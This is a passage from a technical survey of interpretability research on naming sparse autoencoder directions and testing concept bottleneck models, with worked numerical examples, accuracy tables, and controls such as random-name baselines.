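Two of the SAE's directions were named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each direction got the right name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a famous arch bridge, and Lisbon has a famous suspension bridge.

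The table shows how this happens, using invented numbers. The direction is (0.6, 0.8) throughout. The text embeddings are (0.6, 0.8) for "suspension bridge", (0.8, 0.6) for "bridge" and (0, 1) for "lisbon".

| Words available | Name given | Cosine with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | "suspension bridge" | 1.00 |
| "Bridge" and "lisbon" | "bridge" | 0.96 |
| "Lisbon" only | "lisbon" | 0.80 |

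In all three cases, the direction's coefficient for any picture, the reconstruction, and the prediction of any classifier that uses the coefficient are the same. With the smallest vocabulary, the explanation for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge might include "lisbon", and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network had mistaken the location. In SpLiCE, by contrast, deleting "lemon" from the vocabulary changes the decomposition itself.

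A larger vocabulary can't help if the autoencoder hasn't found a direction for the concept. Rao and colleagues found no directions for very fine details such as the body parts of birds. They attribute this to the size and content of CC3M.

### CFM: concepts for each patch, arranged in families

Discover-then-Name decomposes one embedding per picture, so its coefficients don't record where in the picture a concept appears. *CFM* (concept foundation model; Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an SAE on CLIP ViT-B/16's representations of individual patches. It uses about 2 billion patches from a collection of 12 million web images. The SAE has 8,192 directions, of which 12 are active per patch on average.

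CLIP's patch representations are noisy, so CFM first averages each one with those of similar patches. A small added layer, trained to imitate the image encoder DINO, determines which patches count as similar. When the concepts were used to outline objects, leaving out this step lowered the average score of a version trained on ImageNet from 41.4 to 28.3.

CFM arranges its directions in six groups, from about 65 in the first to about 4,400 in the last. Training penalizes the reconstruction error of the first group alone, of the first two together, and so on up to all six. The first group therefore has to learn coarse content, and the later ones add detail. This design is called a Matryoshka SAE, after the nested dolls.

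Wittenmayer and colleagues then look for parent and child concepts. One concept is a parent of another if it is active in most of the patches where the other is active, with each patch weighted by the child's coefficient there. Suppose "sailboat" is active in three patches, with coefficients of 4, 3 and 1, and "ship boat" is active in the first two. The score is (4 + 3) / (4 + 3 + 1) = 0.875, which exceeds the threshold of 0.75, so "ship boat" becomes a parent of "sailboat". Working with patches rather than whole pictures avoids some false links. Cows and fields often appear in the same picture, but a patch that shows a cow usually shows little of the field.

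Many linked concepts may still be related without one being the parent of the other. Wittenmayer and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.5 to classify 1,000 linked pairs. It identified a clear theme in both concepts for 727 pairs, and a clear parent and child in 376 of those. Its choice of parent matched CFM's in 300 of the 376, which the paper reports as an accuracy of 79.8%. It identified no definite parent and child in the other 351 pairs with clear themes, although people in a separate study rated most linked pairs as mostly or fully related.

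The hierarchy also helps with naming. A direction in a later group represents only what its parents leave out, and this remainder may resemble an unrelated word. For example, the direction for baked potatoes was named "Inspiron", a brand of laptop, when it was read without its parents. In a simplified version, "potato" is (1, 0), "baked potato" is (0.8, 0.6) and "laptop" is (−0.3, 0.95). If the parent contributes (1, 0), the child adds (−0.2, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.32 with "baked potato" and almost 1 with "laptop". Adding the parent back gives (0.8, 0.6), which matches "baked potato".

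CFM does this for every direction with parents, weighting each parent by how strongly and how reliably it accompanies the child. It also uses a much larger vocabulary than Discover-then-Name, including multi-word expressions, and has separate sentence templates for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Several directions in the "sun lounger" family still have names that are too general, and shapes or textures without a common name can end up with the name of a similar-looking object, such as "pigs knuckles".

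CFM performs about as well as comparable models without named concepts:

| Task | CFM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 78.9% | 80.2% (linear probe on CLIP) |
| Places365, accuracy | 55.4% | 55.1% (linear probe on CLIP) |
| Outlining objects named in text, average over eight tests | 41.3 | 41.4 (same smoothed CLIP features, no SAE) |

The last row gives the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. These results show that the dictionary keeps most of the information the tasks require, but they don't show whether the names are accurate.

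### Present in the picture, or used by the model?

To test the names, Wittenmayer and colleagues listed the ten strongest concepts for each picture in COCO's validation set. They showed the language model GPT-5-mini the picture with one name at a time and asked whether anything in the picture looked like the concept. As a baseline, they drew ten names at random from the same method's concepts, because a dictionary full of common objects would often be right by chance. GPT-5-mini judged CFM's names present 42.8 percentage points more often than the random ones. The difference was 26.2 points for MSAE, an earlier Matryoshka SAE, and 20.4 for Discover-then-Name.

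In a second test, people described each of 908 directions in one or two words after seeing its top pictures and the regions where it was active. CFM's names were closer in meaning to these descriptions than randomly drawn names. This test is easy to pass, since even a vague or slightly wrong name would usually be closer than a random one.

The first test checks whether the names describe the picture, which Wittenmayer and colleagues note is different from measuring how much a concept contributes to a decision. GPT-5-mini receives no information about the network, so a list of words copied from a good caption would also pass. A name can also pass while misdescribing its direction. For example, if a direction responds only to masts but is named "sailboat", the name will still be correct for nearly every picture of a sailboat.

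Even a correctly named concept may contribute little to the output. When CFM outlines objects, a concept's contribution to a label is its coefficient multiplied by the cosine between its direction and the label's text embedding. Suppose a patch has coefficients of 3 for "sailboat" and 4 for "water", and their cosines with the label "boat" are 0.30 and 0.02. Their contributions are then 0.90 and 0.08. Water is present and has the larger coefficient, but it supplies only about 8% of the total from these two concepts.

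A test on captions provides better evidence of use. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained a small language model to write captions from CFM's reconstructed patches. They then tried to remove each of COCO's object categories from the captions. Another language model read the concepts' names and chose which ones to suppress. This removed trains from 76.9% of the captions that had mentioned one, compared with 6.2% when they steered with CLIP's embedding of the word. For cats the figures were 78.0% and 18.6%, but for forks the word embedding did better, with 61.9% to CFM's 24%.

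On average, CFM's advantage was only 5 percentage points, so a discovered direction does not always work better than the concept's word embedding. But the test connects a name to an effect on the output, which the presence test can't do. The test used a captioning model trained on CFM's reconstructions, so a model that uses CLIP's original representations could respond differently.

### Names written by a multimodal model

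The nearest-word rule depends on the text encoder and a fixed vocabulary. An alternative is to have a model describe the pictures with the highest coefficients for a direction. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) do this in *Concepts from Representations*, with a method called PCBM-ReD. They train an SAE on CLIP embeddings and collect these pictures for each direction. A multimodal model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, describes the features in each picture that help identify its class. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then condenses the descriptions into phrases such as "white bellies", and scores each phrase from 1 to 10 for whether it names something visible, distinguishes the classes and avoids shortcuts such as the background. The method drops phrases with low scores.

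PCBM-ReD uses the SAE only to help choose the vocabulary, and the final decomposition doesn't use the SAE's directions. The method embeds the remaining phrases with CLIP's text encoder, then repeatedly adds the phrase that most improves the reconstruction of a sample of image embeddings. It writes each new embedding as a weighted sum of a few phrase embeddings, much as SpLiCE does, and trains a linear classifier on the reconstructions. A phrase may describe the top pictures well even though its text embedding points in a quite different direction from the SAE direction that grouped them.

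Across 11 datasets, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a linear probe on the original embeddings and 85.7% for LaBo, a concept bottleneck model whose concepts come from a language model alone. Accuracy fell when Gong and colleagues used phrases derived from a different image encoder, which supports their view that a vocabulary should be fitted to the encoder it describes.

The filter against shortcuts makes the explanations less useful for finding faults. In Discover-then-Name, the names "beach" and "canoeing" showed that the bird classifier relied on backgrounds. If such phrases were removed from the vocabulary, a classifier could still use information about the background through other phrases whose embeddings partly encode it, but the background would not be named in the explanation.

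Gong and colleagues also asked 39 volunteers to rate the explanations, including on whether each was causally related to the prediction. PCBM-ReD scored higher than a version that took its concepts only from a language model. But the volunteers could judge only whether an orange beak would be a sensible reason for the label, not whether the classifier used it.

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) tested a method for naming SAE directions in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They examined the first 5,000 of the SAE's 131,072 directions. They gave a larger model the five pictures that most activated each direction, with inactive patches blacked out, and the larger model proposed a name. Unlike an earlier method, theirs also supplied the question and answer that came with each picture. For each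 direction, CLIP then ranked all the proposed names by how well they matched its five pictures. The name proposed for that direction ranked first 45% of the time and in the top five 79% of the time, compared with 15% and 31% for the earlier method.

The new method also proposed far fewer names. It classed 470 directions as visual and 132 as both visual and textual, while the earlier method named 1,391 visual ones. If the percentages apply to all of these, CLIP ranked about 270 of the new method's names first and about 210 of the old method's. Much of the gain may therefore come from leaving difficult directions without a visual name, which also gives CLIP fewer alternatives to rank. Lanza and colleagues also used the same five pictures to write and check each name, so a name that fits those five but not the direction's other pictures would still pass the check.

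### Concepts split across patches

A good name is of limited use if its direction covers only part of the concept. In image models, an SAE may use one direction for some patches of a lawn and another for the rest, so the direction named "grass" misses part of the lawn. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, attribute this partly to the training objective. The objective sums a separate loss for each patch, which is equivalent to assuming that concepts occur independently in neighbouring patches. Shuffling an image's patches would therefore leave the loss unchanged.

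Suppose an image has four patches of grass in a row, and two directions, A and B, each rebuild any of the patches equally well with a coefficient of 1. Using A for all four gives a sparsity penalty of 4, and so does alternating A, B, A, B. The objective is therefore the same whether grass gets one direction or two. Adding the squared differences between the coefficients of neighbouring patches separates the two solutions. This extra term is 0 for the first solution and 6 for the second, where each of the three neighbouring pairs contributes (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2.

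The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, uses a penalty of this kind. Because small objects and edges differ from their surroundings, it divides each patch's coefficients into a smooth part, which should match the neighbours, and a local part, which should contrast with them. Mencattini and colleagues first tested it on artificial data with known concepts and compared it with four standard types of SAE in 300 settings each. It recovered the concepts better than two of the types in every setting, and better than the other two in 98.7% and 85.7% of settings.

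They then trained both kinds on representations from DINOv2 and compared the directions with outlines that people had drawn of objects and regions in ADE20K. For TopK SAEs, the best direction for each class reached on average 57.5% of a linear probe's F1 score, and Spatial-SAE raised this to 65.4%. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.) A measure of how well the coefficients follow the outlines rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

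However, the reconstruction was worse, mainly in details that change from one patch to the next. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts are not found in such details. That is reasonable for floors and ceilings, but a cat's whiskers may fill only a patch or two, and losing them would hardly change scores based on outlines of whole regions.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts don't fit a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined concepts with a continuous range of values in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The representations of the days of the week form a loop, and those of colours form a curved surface. The paper calls these shapes manifolds. Moving a representation along a manifold, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's word probabilities smoothly, so the shape affects the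 output.

An SAE can represent a loop in several ways. Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2), with Monday at (3, 2). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can together reconstruct every day, but both are active each time and neither corresponds to a particular day. The dictionary can instead have seven directions, one pointing at each day. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution because Monday then needs one coefficient of √13, or about 3.6, instead of two that add up to 5.

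The seven directions are also much easier to name, but the names "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on do not show that the days form a loop. To see the loop, you have to multiply each day's direction by its coefficient and plot the resulting points. An explanation made of names and coefficients does not include the directions.

Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution capture and the second shattering. Dilution is in between, with many overlapping directions sharing the manifold. They built artificial data from 48 known manifolds and found that capture was best when about four directions were active at a time. Unrelated directions divided up the manifolds when fewer were active, while some directions were redundant when more were active.

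They then trained five types of SAE on Llama's representations and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a manifold took many more directions than it has dimensions. Among the directions for calendar years, some responded to a particular last digit and others to the decade. A vocabulary of common words has no good name for "years ending in 7", so a nearest-word rule would give such a direction a misleading name.

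There may also be many equally good ways to divide a manifold among directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different dictionaries. This explanation would fit the finding, described in the first section, that the unstable directions of different runs cover much the same region.

If so, it would make sense to name groups of directions. The researchers looked for directions that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They consider the procedure unreliable, because many directions respond to a mixture of things. All of this evidence comes from a language model, so we don't yet know how common dilution is in image encoders.

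### Scores against human annotations

Splitting also makes it harder to compare SAE directions with human labels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches each labelled attribute to a group of directions, which counts as active if any member is. Suppose the first four of eight bird photographs show a striped belly. One direction is active for photographs 1 and 2, and another for 3, 4 and 5. Their F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.57 separately, and 0.89 as a group. The method adds directions one at a time, choosing those that cover cases the group still misses, and stops when F1 no longer improves.

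A direction could still match "duck" well by responding to water, because the two often appear together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. In the second picture, the directions matched to "striped belly" should become active and those matched to "plain belly" should become inactive. Of the measures they tested, only their matching score and TAPAScore, which measures whether directions change in this way, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

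For both CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond worse to the edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. A larger dictionary has more directions that fit the labels by coincidence, and it may split an attribute so finely that an edited picture activates a direction outside the matched group.

CFM's results support the same conclusion. Increasing its dictionary from about 4,000 to 16,000 directions raised ImageNet accuracy only from 78.2% to 78.6%, while a measure of how consistently each direction picks out similar content fell from 0.488 to 0.418.

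## Concept bottleneck models that stay accurate with meaningless names

Several research groups have replaced the concept names in concept bottleneck models (CBMs) with nonsense, and many of the models stayed almost as accurate. So although a CBM predicts only from its concept scores, high accuracy doesn't show that it uses the named concepts. LAD's test of its language anchor didn't include a control with nonsense names.

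### Building a bottleneck without concept labels

Early CBMs needed people to label the concepts in each training picture. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used GPT-3 and CLIP instead. Their model starts from a frozen encoder that turns a picture x into a representation f(x) of d numbers. GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, things often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. Filters then remove long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too close to a class name, and phrases that match none of the training pictures well.

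CLIP scores every training picture against each remaining phrase. The concept layer is a matrix W_c with one row per phrase, and W_c f(x) gives the concept scores for picture x. Training adjusts each row until its scores across the training pictures follow CLIP's scores for that phrase. The method compares the two lists of scores by standardizing them, cubing every entry and taking the cosine. Cubing gives most of the weight to the best matches, since a standardized score of 3 becomes 27 while a score of 1 stays at 1.

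A second matrix, W_F, turns the concept scores into class scores. Oikarinen and colleagues keep it sparse, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet, their model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original ResNet-50 and 74.4% for a similarly sparse classifier on the original features.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which has a simpler concept layer. The rows of W_c are CLIP's text embeddings of the phrases, and training adjusts only the final weights.

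### Why the names can drop out

Ignoring constant offsets, the label-free model's output is

y = W_F W_c f(x).

The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on f(x). Whether it can be *any* linear classifier depends on W_c. Suppose V is the weight matrix of a classifier trained directly on f(x), without concepts. If W_c has full column rank, which requires at least d concepts with d linearly independent rows, it has a left inverse:

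W_c⁺ = (W_cᵀ W_c)⁻¹ W_cᵀ, so that W_c⁺ W_c = I.

Setting W_F = V W_c⁺ then gives W_F W_c f(x) = V f(x), so the CBM reproduces V's output exactly for every picture. The phrases influence W_c during training, but the derivation uses only the rank of W_c. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*.

Take a representation with two numbers and three concepts named "yeoxs", "tihgu" and "qkfns", whose rows in W_c are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 1). A picture with f(x) = (3, 1) gets concept scores of 4, 2 and 7. Suppose the original classifier uses the first number as its score for "cat" and the second as its score for "dog". The CBM can recover both:

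cat = ½ yeoxs + ½ tihgu = 2 + 1 = 3,
dog = ½ yeoxs − ½ tihgu = 2 − 1 = 1.

According to this explanation, the picture shows a cat because it scores high on "yeoxs" and "tihgu". Renaming these concepts "whiskers" and "pointy ears" would make the explanation sound sensible without changing any of the numbers.

The third concept creates another problem, because the same scores also follow from

cat = qkfns − yeoxs = 7 − 4 = 3,
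dog = 2 yeoxs − qkfns = 8 − 7 = 1.

Now "yeoxs" counts against "cat". When there are more concepts than dimensions, the predictions do not determine whether a concept counts for or against a class. A sparsity penalty would favour the first version because its weights are smaller, regardless of what the words mean.

### Fewer concepts, or a sparser classifier

If "yeoxs" were the only concept, pictures at (3, 1) and (1, 3) would both score 4, and no final layer could tell them apart. A small bottleneck therefore loses information. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how much a random one can lose. They draw the entries of W_c from a normal distribution and try to rebuild a class score with weights w from k concepts. The expected squared error is at most

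λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the variance of f(x) along its most variable direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added. The actual error may be much smaller, because f(x) varies less in other directions, and a classifier only needs the right class to come first.

An earlier paper, *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), classified the bird species in CUB from CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers. It compared GPT-3's descriptions with phrases of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, classification was equally accurate with either kind. With 256, the random phrases reduced accuracy only a little, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply.

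Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases have nearly perpendicular embeddings, so 512 of them preserve almost everything in the picture's embedding. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did better than random words when only a few were used. With many, they did worse because their embeddings point in similar directions. Accuracy therefore depends partly on how spread out the embeddings are, which is separate from the phrases' relevance.

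A sparse final layer limits how many scores each class can use, even when the bottleneck has thousands. Srivastava and colleagues compare models that average five nonzero weights per class. They train the concept layer of their own model, VLG-CBM, on labels from an object detector. The model called "Random" has an untrained concept layer.

| Data and encoder | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
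| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Sparsity hurts the random layer badly in most rows, but in the last row the random layer beats the label-free CBM by 15 points. This is probably because the encoder had already learned to separate the 200 species, so the final layer could find a few useful directions among 512 arbitrary ones. A deployed classifier's encoder has usually been trained on the classes being explained too, so a limit of five concepts gives weak protection against meaningless names.

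An explanation that lists only five concepts can also leave out others that the prediction depends on. When Srivastava and colleagues kept just the five largest weights per class on CUB, 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, also limit the concepts, by arranging the classes in a tree and giving each branching point its own small set. A decision about cats then doesn't use vehicle concepts such as "doors". They report that this reduces the accuracy gained from random concepts, and that the model matches an ordinary CBM with the same number of concepts.

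### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues ran the most direct test of the linearity problem, on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They took concept names from GPT-3, from Wikipedia's article on Roman law ("mancipatio", "magistrate") and from a generator of random letter strings. They trained the concept layer on scores from SAIL, a model that matches images with text as CLIP does. Linear CBMs reached over 85% accuracy with either the legal terms or the random strings. The 2,500 random strings outnumbered the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50's representation, so there were enough concepts for full column rank.

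Their remedy is to make the concept layer non-linear. Two matrices replace W_c, with a ReLU between them:

concept scores = W₂ ReLU(W₁ f(x)).

With this change, replacing GPT-3's phrases with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, and results varied more from run to run.

The change also lowers accuracy when the names are relevant. To recover some of that accuracy, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, which trains the final layer to imitate a second classifier, here a linear probe on f(x) with 91.3% accuracy.

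| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

### What the non-linear layer leaves open

The ReLU keeps the model from reducing to a linear classifier on f(x), but there is still no nonlinearity between W₂ and the final layer W_F. The output is W_F W₂ h(x), where h(x) = ReLU(W₁ f(x)), so the earlier derivation applies with h(x) in place of f(x). If W₂ has full column rank, the final layer can reproduce any linear classifier on h(x), whatever the concepts are called.

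The ReLU doesn't have to remove any information either. ResNet-50's pooled representation contains no negative numbers, so if the first layer copied it, the ReLU would leave it unchanged. For other encoders, two hidden units can represent any number a, positive or negative, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. A wide enough hidden layer could therefore preserve all of f(x).

Any protection must come from training, where the concept layer learns only to predict SAIL's scores, so h(x) can lose information those scores don't require. But SAIL's scores are linear in its embedding of the picture, so a sufficiently varied set of nonsense strings could pass on that entire embedding, including its information about the class. The strings in this experiment may have done worse partly because their text embeddings are too similar, as are those of "red wings" and "yellow wings".

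The non-linear model in that comparison was the distilled one, so a loss of 25 points from about 85% leaves roughly 60% accuracy with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes.

The experiment shows that the choice of phrases affects the non-linear model's accuracy, but it cannot show that each score matches its own phrase, because swapping two names after training leaves every prediction the same. Distillation may worsen this problem, because the probe being imitated has no concepts and the final layer can copy it using any class information in the scores. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models need further study for this reason.

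### An entropy measure of relevance

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a set of phrases before training. A model such as SAIL scores a picture against every phrase. The method standardizes the scores, keeps the 100 highest and converts them with a softmax into probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀. It then computes the entropy,

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

and averages it over the pictures. If all 100 phrases match equally well, H is log 100, or 4.605. If a few stand out, H is lower, which should indicate that the phrases suit the pictures. A second version averages the scores within each class before computing H.

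| Data and scoring model | Relevant phrases | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| CUB, SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| Places365, SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| ImageNet100, CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| CUB, CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| Places365, CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the measure clearly separates relevant phrases from Roman law terms. On ImageNet100, the entropy for relevant phrases is equivalent to 39 equally likely phrases, compared with 90 for Roman law. With CLIP, the two sets score almost the same on ImageNet100, and Roman law looks more suitable on the other two datasets. Roman law also looks more suitable on ImageNet100 with FLAIR, another model of this type. The paper nonetheless describes the separation as clear across all models.

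Even where the measure works, it describes only how SAIL matches phrases with pictures. It uses neither the classifier's encoder nor the trained concept layer, so it can help choose a vocabulary but can't check the names in a finished CBM.

### When the concept labels reveal the class

Information leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the label that the concepts themselves do not. The linearity problem is one cause. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses a random-name test to show that the procedure for labelling the training pictures is another.

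VLG-CBM assigns concepts to classes, and its object detector looks for a concept only in pictures of the assigned class. The test replaced the real concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza". If "bird pizza" is assigned to the cardinal, the detector will mark it as present in some pictures of cardinals and never in a picture of another bird, so a concept layer trained on these labels learns to detect cardinals.

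The study measures how many concepts a prediction needs by counting the largest contributions that together make up 95% of the total. For contributions of 6, 3.5 and 0.5, the count is two. VLG-CBM with random names came close to the original classifier's accuracy of 76.7% on CUB while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this kind of leakage, because a single score is enough to reveal the class.

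When the detector searched every picture for every concept, accuracy fell for both real and random names, and real names did only slightly better when few concepts were allowed. This version of VLG-CBM reached 69.1% with five concepts. Srivastava and colleagues' untrained layer had reached 68.9% on the same dataset under a slightly different limit of five weights per class. Much of VLG-CBM's lead on CUB in the earlier table may therefore come from the labelling procedure.

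The study's own model takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder and uses GPT-4.1 to label pictures from all classes. It reached 73.7% accuracy with five concepts. The model was more accurate with real names than with random words when predictions used three to five concepts, but this advantage disappeared at ten or more. Accuracy with random words stayed far above chance throughout.

Human labels can leak in the same way. In the standard version of CUB, a majority vote sets the concepts for each species, and every picture of that species gets the same concepts, even if the tail or legs are out of view. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could recognize the species, look up its concepts and get every one right. They found that these labels agree with the original picture-by-picture annotations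 only about 82% of the time.

The best classifier trained directly on the picture-by-picture annotations identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used CBMs exceed 70%. Leakage doesn't explain the whole gap, because a single annotator labelled each picture, sometimes wrongly, and a yes-or-no label omits visual detail that a score can legitimately contain. But the gap is too large for 70% accuracy to count as evidence that a model reasons from the listed concepts.

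### WaffleCLIP: random words in the prompt

Random words had also worked as well as descriptive ones in CLIP's zero-shot classification, which has no trained final layer. One way to improve such a classifier is to add descriptions from GPT-3 to the class name, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", and average the picture's similarity to several such prompts. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters and called the result WaffleCLIP.

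| Prompt | Average accuracy on eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34% |
| With GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56% |
| With random words and characters | 58.57% |
| With GPT-3's descriptions of another class | 55.03% |

The linearity problem can't explain WaffleCLIP's result, because the method involves no training. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many versions of a prompt, which gives a more robust embedding of the class. Every prompt still contains the class name, which accounts for most of the accuracy, so the result does not show that CLIP can classify from nonsense alone.

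The last row shows that descriptions can matter, since the wrong ones lower accuracy on average. On CUB, however, giving each species another bird's description left accuracy unchanged at 52.5%. Adding a broad category such as "food" or "land use" to the plain prompt, where GPT-3 found a suitable one, helped more, raising the average to 58.96%.

### Controls for a claim about names

A concept bottleneck model's accuracy is evidence for its concept names only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of the same model with meaningless names. The comparison should keep the encoder, the number of concepts, the sparsity and the labelling procedure fixed, since each can change the result. Random strings may do badly just because their embeddings are similar to each other, so the comparison should also include real words from an unrelated field.

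*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two further controls. One shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures and retrains the model, which should reduce its accuracy to chance. The other replaces the predicted concepts with their true values, which should raise accuracy if the final layer relies on the concepts as named. It did for three of the models tested, but it sharply lowered the accuracy of the label-free CBM. Some of that drop could reflect lost detail, because a true value records only whether a concept is present.

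*Measuring What Matters* (2026) also measures leakage directly, by computing how much information each concept's prediction gives about the label beyond what the concept's true value gives. A low score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts. One model in the paper scored close to zero because it predicts the label from the picture without using them.

None of these controls tests whether a score for "curved beak" depends on the beak. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by covering the relevant part of the bird, and found that the scores barely changed in a concept embedding model, a common variant of the CBM. The researchers also cite an experiment in which a label-free CBM's scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted.

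They then restricted each score to a small patch of the picture. The accuracy a classifier could reach from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% possible with the human annotations. But when training used the species-level labels, scores named after the body, wings and tail often relied on the head. Tests should therefore compare the effect of covering the named part with the effect of covering other parts of similar size. If covering the head lowers the score for "striped wings" more than covering the wings does, the score has the wrong name.

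## Concept cones: testing whether named and discovered directions agree

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can be accurate even if its concept names are wrong, and many different sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries can reconstruct the same data equally well. Rocchi and colleagues use CBMs to check SAEs. They train both on the same frozen representation, then measure how well the SAE's directions can rebuild the directions the CBM learned from labelled concepts. A close match would be a reason to prefer that SAE's dictionary over the others.

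### How much a dictionary depends on the training run

The check is needed because SAE dictionaries vary so much between runs. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs shared only 30% of their directions on Llama 3 8B and 42% on the much smaller Pythia-160M. They count a direction as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary entry both match those of the same direction in the other run, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Even across nine runs, about 35% of a run's directions appeared in no other.

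Some of these unmatched directions were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest direction in another run responded to fragments of words. A single run therefore misses concepts that another would find.

In Paulo and Belrose's tests, larger dictionaries and more active directions reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability rose with training when 64 or 128 directions were active at a time, but stayed near zero with 256. It also reports that six statistics from a single run predicted which directions would recur, with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone.

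*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the coefficients can vary too, even where the dictionaries are fairly stable. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the encoder, which computes all coefficients in one linear pass. They instead optimize the coefficients separately for each input, as SpLiCE does. This made dictionaries 17.6% and coefficients 35.9% more consistent across runs than the average of six SAE methods.

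*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to restrict each direction to a weighted average of real representations. *Aligned Training* (2026) disputes that this helps and attributes the gain in stability to starting the runs from the same initial values.

Some of the variation may be harmless. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in artificial data, SAEs can recover the region a multi-dimensional concept occupies while dividing it into different directions in each run. Rocchi and colleagues compare combinations of directions, which allows for such differences.

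### The cone and the containment hypothesis

For a dictionary with directions d₁ to d_c, the concept cone is the set of all non-negative combinations:

C(D) = { α₁d₁ + … + α_c d_c, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 }.

An SAE's coefficients are non-negative, and so are a CBM's concept scores when it converts them to values between 0 and 1. Rocchi and colleagues therefore describe both models as learning a cone. The SAE's cone is trained to reconstruct representations well, and the CBM's to support its predictions and match the concept labels. The description fits the CBM less well because its classifier uses only the scores and never adds up the directions.

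Suppose an SAE has found the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their cone is every sum of the two with non-negative coefficients, which forms a wedge between them when they are drawn as arrows from the origin. A CBM trained on labelled pictures has the direction (0.8, 0.4) for "whiskers" and (0, 1) for "green eyes". The whiskers direction lies inside the cone because it is the sum of half of each SAE direction. Rebuilding the green eyes direction exactly would take 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.75 × (1, 0), which has a negative coefficient, so it lies outside. The nearest point in the cone is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64).

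The containment hypothesis is that if an SAE has captured the meaningful structure of a representation, the CBM's directions should lie in or near its cone, and each should need only a few SAE directions. Rocchi and colleagues don't expect the reverse, because an SAE should also find things that nobody labelled. For each named direction v, they solve

minimize ‖v − αD‖² + λ‖α‖₁, subject to α ≥ 0.

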